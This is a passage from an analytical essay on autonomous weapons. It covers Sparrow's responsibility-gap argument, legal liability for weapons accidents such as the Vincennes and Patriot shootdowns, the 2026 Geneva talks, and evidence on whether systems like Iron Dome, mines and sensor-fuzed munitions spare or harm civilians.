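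5. Using the weapon is therefore unethical.

He defends the first step partly as a matter of respect, since a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people behind them. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave no one to blame, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this typical. One unexplained shootdown would therefore not prove his point.

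Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control but understands too little to deserve punishment. International law punishes those who recruit child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court sentenced the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to 14 years for enlisting children under 15 and using them to fight. States could likewise make it a crime to deploy a weapon that nobody can control, which would give a court someone to try. But the charge would be for deploying the weapon, as Lubanga's was for recruiting and using children, so it would not make anyone responsible for each death.

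Sparrow's argument hardly applies to a weapon that only matches targets to a fixed profile. He writes that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A Harpy has no reasons of its own for attacking a radar. If it hits an airport's radar because someone loaded the wrong signal, the fault lies with whoever loaded it or failed to check it.

Anti-personnel mines complicate this, because Sparrow thinks they fail his first condition even though they are simpler than a Harpy. Nobody who lays one takes responsibility for deciding who dies, which he considers a sign of profound disrespect. If he is right, simple weapons should be judged by how much the user decided beforehand. An officer who sends a Harpy against a known air-defence network has decided much more about who dies than one who scatters munitions over a busy road.

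### Accepting responsibility in advance

One common reply is that commanders already answer for risks they knowingly take. An officer who orders an artillery barrage, knowing that some shells will land off target, is responsible for those shells. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its targets, because the officer would then take the blame for a decision he or she did not make. Robillard's point that a machine's behaviour comes from people's earlier decisions also counts against this objection, because those people would then remain responsible.

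Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general, could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, even without any other causal link to it. This answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the general would have volunteered. It would also give the general a strong reason to insist on good testing. But promising to take the blame does not make a person guilty of a crime, so the proposal works better for resignations, apologies and compensation than for prison sentences.

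Responsibility can also be shared among the engineers who built the target profile, the lawyers who approved the weapon and the officer who chose the area. But even if each did a reasonable job, the weapon may still hit a school bus. In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, Akkus (2020) found split responsibility "impracticable and defective" as a remedy. Akkus concludes that a person must be responsible for selecting the target and deciding to attack, and that the weapon should be unable to do either without human input.

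Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people use one name for several different problems. There is a gap in culpability when nobody deserves blame, and a gap in moral accountability when the people involved cannot understand or explain what they did. A gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain a decision to a court, a parliament or the public. A gap in active responsibility arises when people don't know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

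Different responsibility gaps call for different remedies. In April 2003 the officer ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" without meaning to fire, by Hawley's account. Better training or a clearer procedure could have solved that problem of active responsibility. A published inquiry can close a gap in public accountability even if nobody deserves punishment. Sparrow's argument concerns the gap in culpability, which better engineering is least likely to close.

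### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a claim against it doesn't generally require proof that anyone meant harm. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation for violations. A 1907 Hague convention contains nearly the same rule. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Geneva group's 2022 report stated that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits involving these weapons.

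A state is responsible only if it broke a rule. If a crew took every feasible precaution and the weapon still destroyed an airliner in a freak accident, the state can argue that it did not violate the law of armed conflict. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state. The claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction. The claim normally belongs to the victims' government, which may drop it to preserve good relations with the attacker.

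### The commander and the criminal courts

Commanders have a duty to prevent and suppress violations by the people under them. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so a commander is not liable under this rule if no human subordinate has committed one. Akkus rejects attempts to extend the doctrine to machines.

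If a colonel learns on Monday that a munition has been hitting lorries and sends out the same type unchanged on Tuesday, the colonel has made a new decision knowing about the fault, and a prosecutor could examine that decision directly.

Direct criminal liability is hard to establish because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. The court's statute covers people who mean to cause a result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The invented munitions described earlier wrongly match 1 per cent of other objects. In a valley with 1,000 trucks, the chance that they match no truck is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If enough munitions were in the air, an officer who knew those figures practically knew that the munitions would strike civilians. In the stretch of sea, where the chance of any wrong match was only about 10 per cent, the officer took a risk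 but didn't know that anyone would be hurt.

Judges have disagreed about whether consciously taking such a risk is enough to make an officer guilty of a war crime. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court has generally read its own statute more strictly. Carelessness is not enough under either approach. An officer who never asked about the error rate may therefore be safer from a war crimes charge than one who asked and went ahead, which gives officers a reason not to ask. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court.

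An accident that is not a war crime may still be an offence under national military law. American service members, for example, can face a court martial for negligent homicide, or for dereliction of duty through simple neglect.

### What happened after the accidents

The Pentagon disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In 1990 Captain Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his period in command of the Vincennes. Families sued the US government and companies that built the Aegis system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It held that American law bars claims over the military's combat activities in wartime, and applied the same reasoning to the manufacturers.

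Iran had meanwhile sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the attack, for $131.8 million, which also covered unrelated financial claims. Of this, $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

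Much less is public about the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. There is no public record that the US military court-martialled anyone for either one, and Central Command's finding that the Tornado's attackers acted in "perceived self-defense" left little basis for a charge. Lieutenant White's family could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the government is not liable for injuries incident to military service. There seems to be no published figure for any special payment to the families of the three dead airmen.

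The same is broadly true of the nine soldiers who died at Lohatla in South Africa in 2007. The official explanation was a broken pin, which directed attention to the gun's maintenance and manufacture and away from its operators. No prosecution or payment to the families is publicly known.

People made the decision to fire in the cases below.

| Accident | Dead | The mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
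| Northern Iraq, April 1994 | 26 | American fighter pilots took two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones | The Air Force dropped charges against one pilot, and a court martial acquitted an officer aboard the radar aircraft |
| Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, April 2002 | 4 | An American pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training | The Air Force dropped manslaughter charges, then reprimanded the pilot and fined him about $5,700 |
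| Southern Iraq, March 2003 | 1 | An American pilot attacked a British convoy | No court martial, though a British coroner ruled the killing unlawful in 2007 |
| Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015 | 42 | An American gunship attacked a hospital | The military disciplined 16 people, charged none and paid $6,000 for each death |
| Near Tehran, January 2020 | 176 | An Iranian missile crew took an airliner for a cruise missile | An Iranian court sentenced the crew's commander to 13 years and nine others to between one and three; Iran offered $150,000 for each victim |

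Three of these five accidents led to criminal charges, compared with none of the others, as far as is publicly known. But there are few cases, most of them American, and the Vincennes also belongs with the cases of human decision, since its captain chose to fire. Only the Tehran case ended in prison sentences. Many of the victims' families dismissed that trial as a sham, and four governments took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023.

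The Tarnak Farm pilot had heard an instruction to hold fire before he announced that he was attacking in self-defence. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had a screen that showed the aircraft as an incoming missile, and rules that allowed them to shoot. It is much easier to charge somebody who disregarded an instruction than somebody who believed the equipment. In 2007 Sparrow asked whether a pilot who relied on a computer's false picture of the battle could still be responsible. Automation may therefore protect people from blame even when they make the final decision, because it gives them a good reason for their mistake.

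### What the Geneva group agreed

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS said that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations, and for acting on the findings.

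The duty to investigate met resistance in the final week. On 2 September 2026 Ukraine told the group that this duty is already customary law and is not exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction, according to the United Nations transcript. Mozambique supported the mechanisms but wanted each state to decide how to set them up. The next day, according to the United Nations record, the chair said he had adjusted two of the paragraphs to reflect "varying national obligations". He had also cut one of them, apparently the one on investigations, to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

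The accountability measures that remained in the adopted report are a modest gain. No government had argued that a machine could bear responsibility, so none had to change its position to agree that it can't.

The removal of "traceability" matters more for anyone investigating an accident. Britain had told the meeting that the term concerns the ability to reconstruct an AI system's data, history and decision logic, and suggested that "explainability" would cover it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text contains neither term. An autonomous weapon can leave a better record than a frightened soldier's memory, and Akkus counts this digital trail among its benefits. But the designers must build the weapon to keep this record, and the state that fired it decides who may read it.

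Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is true of individual blame, since people can hardly be guilty of what they could not influence, but the claim is too strong for states, which can pay for damage that none of their soldiers controlled.

### Law or the will to investigate

Long before weapons with fixed profiles became controversial, states chose not to treat honest mistakes in war as war crimes, whether the mistake comes from a pilot or a radar. That choice mostly explains the lack of convictions over these weapons. Armed forces could still often bring lesser charges under their own codes, and they have the recordings, the maintenance files and the witnesses. Existing law would have allowed the United States to publish a fuller account of White's death than the summary it released.

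The law itself is weakest on compensation. The families of Flight 655 had no remedy in American courts and depended on their government, which could invoke a treaty and was willing to litigate for years. Families whose government is an ally of the attacker, or is itself the attacker, have much less chance of compensation. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault, much as the owner of a dangerous factory may have to. That would not answer Sparrow's question about guilt, but it would give the state that fires the weapon a financial reason to find out why it went wrong.

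## Whether these weapons spare or cost civilian lives

Supporters of autonomous weapons often claim that machines could fight more carefully than people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, first set out this claim in full in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until the target is certain. It would also lack the human tendency to interpret new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thought had contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655.

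Arkin's evidence about how soldiers behave came partly from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and only 47 per cent of the soldiers agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. Arkin designed software called an ethical governor, which would check each attack a robot proposed against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He expected robots with this software to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He had no finished weapon on which to test this.

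Deptula, a retired American air force general, makes a similar case today. He adds that uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before striking, and that faster attacks could shorten wars. But his most concrete example is of a person being careful. When he commanded patrols over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, he ordered crews to use bombs containing no explosive against missile launchers that Iraqi forces had placed near protected sites. He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets. This argument is weak because a weapon can select targets badly.

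Whether these weapons spare civilians depends on what they are compared with. Arkin compares robots with soldiers under stress, Deptula mentions unguided artillery barrages, and in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* Wood compares a drone with a bomb that destroys a whole building. A weapon could kill fewer civilians than any of these and still kill more than a pilot who watches the target on video, or than no attack at all. For a defensive system, the obvious comparison is with letting an incoming missile land.

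### Iron Dome

In eight days of fighting in November 2012, the Israeli military counted 421 Iron Dome interceptions and 58 rockets that hit urban areas, a success rate of 88 per cent against the rockets it considered dangerous. If those counts are right, Iron Dome prevented about 1,778 casualties, including the wounded, and $80 million of property damage, as Armstrong calculated in *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system*. Those casualties would probably have included 36 to 49 deaths, since two per cent of Israel's rocket casualties died that month and nearly three per cent died in the 2006 war with Hezbollah. For the 2014 war, INFORMS, the operations research society that published the study, gives 525 casualties prevented, again if the military's claims were true.

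Several engineers doubted those claims. An interceptor has to destroy the warhead, because a rocket with a damaged casing can still fall on a town and explode. Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol separately studied videos of interceptors approaching rockets. Lloyd estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of attempts succeeded, and Postol fewer than 5 per cent. Defenders of the system replied that amateur footage was a poor basis for such estimates.

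Israeli police counted 109 urban hits in 2012, nearly twice the army's figure. Using the police count would lower the interception rate only to 79 per cent (421 ÷ 530). The number of those 421 interceptions that destroyed a warhead matters more.

Armstrong tried to answer this in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* by comparing wars fought with and without Iron Dome. Interceptors protect both people and buildings, but sirens and shelters mainly protect people. A fall in property damage per rocket is therefore evidence that interceptors work, and a larger fall in casualties per rocket is evidence that sirens and shelters work too.

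Israelis made 6.7 insurance claims for every rocket that arrived in 2006, when they had no interceptors, and 1.2 in 2014. After adjusting for warhead size, Armstrong found that the 2014 rate was 75 per cent below that of 2006 and 59 per cent below that of the 2008–09 Gaza war. He concluded that Iron Dome had stopped 59 to 75 per cent of the dangerous rockets in 2014, and that better shelters and warnings had cut deaths by a further 63 to 72 per cent. For 2012 he estimated that it stopped at most 32 per cent, and one of his comparisons showed no benefit.

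Armstrong's percentages cover the whole country, including towns that no battery defended, so they should be somewhat lower than the military's. He also acknowledges that his method shows only correlation. His figures are still the best public evidence that Iron Dome has protected civilians, because insurance claims do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a video. However, the figures do not separate automatic launches from those a soldier approved, so they are evidence only about interceptors in general.

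Iron Dome's protection also has a limit. According to an Israeli television report cited in *Israel faced 'unprecedented, sustained' bombardment during Iran war, official says* (Abushamala, 2026), an army investigation found that nearly half of about 3,700 rockets fired in the first four hours of 7 October 2023 were not intercepted and that batteries ran out of interceptors within hours. Some of those rockets were presumably heading for open ground, so Iron Dome did not necessarily fail half the time.

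### Debris and stray rounds

A successful interception can still kill people below. The United Arab Emirates reported that on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran it intercepted 195 of 209 drones and 132 of 137 ballistic missiles, and that the other five missiles fell into the sea (Binnie 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Debris from one drone killed one person and injured seven at Abu Dhabi's airport, MEED reported in *UAE air defences hold firm in face of Iranian attacks*. On 17 March, falling debris killed Ismail Salim Khan, a 47-year-old grandfather from Pakistan, in another part of Abu Dhabi, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm.

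Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran's missiles and drones* later put the country's death toll at eleven after 2,156 attacks. Two died when wreckage from an intercepted missile hit their car. If the total also includes the airport victim and Khan, debris caused at least four of the eleven deaths. The defences may still have done more good than harm, because the missiles and drones might have killed many more people if they had reached their targets.

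On 9 March an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. The American military blamed an Iranian drone. Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters that nearly two weeks later, Bahrain's government said a Patriot had been involved in intercepting an Iranian drone.

Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the Patriot interceptor caused most of the damage. A video showed it flying unusually low, at about 240 metres, and a flash 1.3 seconds after it passed behind a building. The neighbourhood had no crater or drone wreckage, and fragments had hit a house about 120 metres farther along the interceptor's path. They think the battery most likely fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. They would consider it irresponsible if the crew had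 deliberately aimed at something so low over houses. Neither they nor the two governments have said whether the battery was in automatic mode.

Ships' guns have killed people by accident in exercises. In 1983 the Phalanx gun on USS Antrim destroyed a target drone, but the wreckage hit the ship and killed a civilian instructor. In 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso kept firing at a drone as it fell, and some rounds struck USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. There seems to be no published count of civilians hit by stray rounds from these guns in combat.

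### Mines and munitions that search for targets

Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to *Landmine Monitor* figures reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). At least 1,955 died, and 84 per cent of the victims whose status was known were civilians, The Insider reported in *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). Half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

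The total includes people hurt by shells and bombs that had failed to explode. Improvised mines alone caused 1,530 of the casualties, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). The reported civilian share is probably too high, because armies at war rarely publish their own losses. Even so, thousands of civilian casualties a year are strong evidence of harm, whether or not Sari is right that mines are not autonomous weapons.

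Much less evidence exists on sensor-fuzed munitions. The US Air Force dropped 88 CBU-105 bombs in Iraq in 2003, carrying 3,520 submunitions called skeets, or 40 per bomb. A skeet that finds no vehicle is meant to destroy itself or become harmless. American law has allowed exports of such weapons only if no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions fail to work, and the manufacturer, Textron, said its bomb met that standard. At exactly 1 per cent, the bombs dropped in Iraq would have left about 35 live skeets on the ground, and each bomb would have had about a one in three chance of leaving at least one (1 − 0.99^40).

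After the Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105 in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found unexploded skeets, some still attached to their canisters, and reported at least five civilians wounded in two attacks. This is good evidence that the weapon sometimes fails, but it does not give a failure rate, because investigators cannot count the skeets that worked. A failure rate also would not show how often skeets hit the wrong vehicle, and no army seems to have published figures on that. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) reports 1,063 casualties from all cluster munitions in 2025, a figure that does not separate out sensor-fuzed types.

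No independent body appears to have published a count of what radar-hunting munitions have hit. Deptula lists the Harpy and the Harop among systems he calls proven, but cites no results. In May 2025 India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with drones and destroyed one defence system at Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down more than two dozen Harops and that the attacks had killed a civilian. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, and neither said whether an operator had chosen each target.

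### Airliners and the crews that shot them down

Human crews also make terrible mistakes. Missiles have brought down three airliners since 2014, killing 512 people.

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon as a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence for their part in obtaining and deploying the launcher. Investigators never publicly identified its crew. The judges thought the crew may well have believed they were firing at a military aircraft.

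Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's civil aviation authority found that the missile launcher's radar was misaligned by 107 degrees after a move, so the aircraft seemed to be approaching the city when it was climbing away from the airport. The operator couldn't reach the command centre, fired without permission, and fired again about 30 seconds later. Canadian officials who examined the case in 2021 found no evidence of premeditation but thought that Iran had not fully explained the attack.

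On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was damaged near Grozny in Russia and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. According to Kazakhstan's preliminary report, unidentified objects from outside made holes in the aircraft. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the jet while air defences were targeting Ukrainian drones. Neither account shows whether a person approved each launch, so this case is weaker evidence about human judgement than the other two.

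These shootdowns support Arkin's point that people can be dangerously wrong, but they don't show that software would have done better. Near Tehran, a computer using the same misaligned radar would have calculated the same wrong heading. The airliner would have survived if the launcher had been unable to fire without permission, but an ordinary lock could have ensured that too. The Buk launcher in Ukraine apparently worked without the command vehicle and search radar that normally help a crew identify aircraft.

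In all three cases, authorities had left the airspace open to airliners while air defences were active below. Closing it would have protected the passengers whether a person or a computer chose the target. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace before MH17 was hit.

Nobody knows how many airliners such crews have correctly left alone, so the three cases don't give an error rate. For the same reason, one can't compare the 512 deaths with the single death in April 2003 that Hawley attributes to an automatic Patriot launch.

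### Why the families differ

Three conditions explain most of the differences between the families.

| Family | How distinct the target is | How long the weapon stays active | Civilians nearby | Public evidence of effects on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket and missile defence | Very distinct, but aircraft can resemble missiles | Seconds for each engagement | Often, under the interception | Good estimates for Iron Dome, scattered reports of debris |
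| Radar-hunting munitions | Distinct by signal, though some civilian radars may match | Up to nine hours | Depends on the search area | Almost none |
| Sensor-fuzed munitions | A vehicle's heat and outline | Under a minute, unless a skeet fails | Depends on the column and the road | A few investigations of failures |
| Landmines | Any sufficient weight or movement | Often years | Very often, once people return | Yearly casualty counts |

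Wood points out that warships have no civilian counterparts and that an incoming missile can only be hostile. He also accepts that radar-homing missiles may strike civilian radars and that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farm or construction machinery for tanks. His argument for autonomy is therefore strongest for ship guns and similar systems. It is less convincing for weapons that target aircraft, because in several of these accidents crews and computers misread the speed and identification signals that he says distinguish military aircraft.

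How long a weapon stays active matters most for mines. Mines and unexploded ordnance caused 1,602 casualties in Syria in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, although the government had already fallen. Refugees were returning to farm fields where these weapons remained. A munition that searched the same fields for ten minutes could not hurt people who returned a year later, unless it failed to explode.

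### Whether safer defence prolongs fighting

Some critics argue that an effective defense against attack makes war easier to tolerate. Leaders whose own towns are safe face less pressure to negotiate, and the other side's civilians suffer more of the harm. A similar argument applies to weapons that spare an attacker's soldiers, since a government may start a war more readily if few of its own people will die.

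Supporters reply that rocket defenses remove a reason to attack. According to INFORMS, if Iron Dome worked as claimed, it made an invasion of Gaza six to eight times less valuable to Israel as a way of preventing rocket casualties. In 2012 Israel gathered troops on the border but did not invade.

Israel did invade Gaza in 2014, however. By one estimate in The Strategy Bridge's *Are Israeli Operations Against Gaza Rockets Productive?*, that campaign prevented two deaths and 84 injuries from rockets in Israel. United Nations investigators counted more than 2,200 Palestinians killed, about two-thirds of them civilians. Israel invaded to destroy tunnels as well as to stop the rockets.

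Two wars are too few to show whether Iron Dome encourages or discourages fighting. The objection would also apply to shelters, which saved many Israeli lives in 2014 and which few people would want to remove. It seems a better argument for pressing governments to negotiate than for leaving towns undefended.

### What data would settle the matter

To test the claim of greater care, researchers would need a record of every time a force activated a weapon, even if it did not fire. The record would have to show the mode, the area and duration, what the weapon engaged, what it hit, and how many civilians it harmed. Researchers would need the same information for weapons that people aimed on similar missions.

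Error rates would still be uncertain because there are few cases to count. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in Iraq in 2003 mistakenly hit friendly aircraft, but with so few engagements the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. Combining records from several armed forces would narrow that range if the forces counted errors in the same way.

Armed forces hold most of this information. Navies have the logs of their ship guns, the Israeli military knows where its interceptors exploded and where rockets landed, and Harpy users know what they programmed it to attack. Manufacturers hold test results. Both have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because an enemy could use a list of a radar's mistakes to defeat the radar. But they could publish totals by weapon and mode without giving the place or date of each attack, or let an independent body inspect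 the full records.

Outside investigators can count casualties from mines more easily than casualties from autonomous loitering munitions because they can find the victims and the remaining mines on the ground. After a strike by a loitering munition, they may be able to identify the wreckage, but they usually can't tell from it whether a person chose the target.
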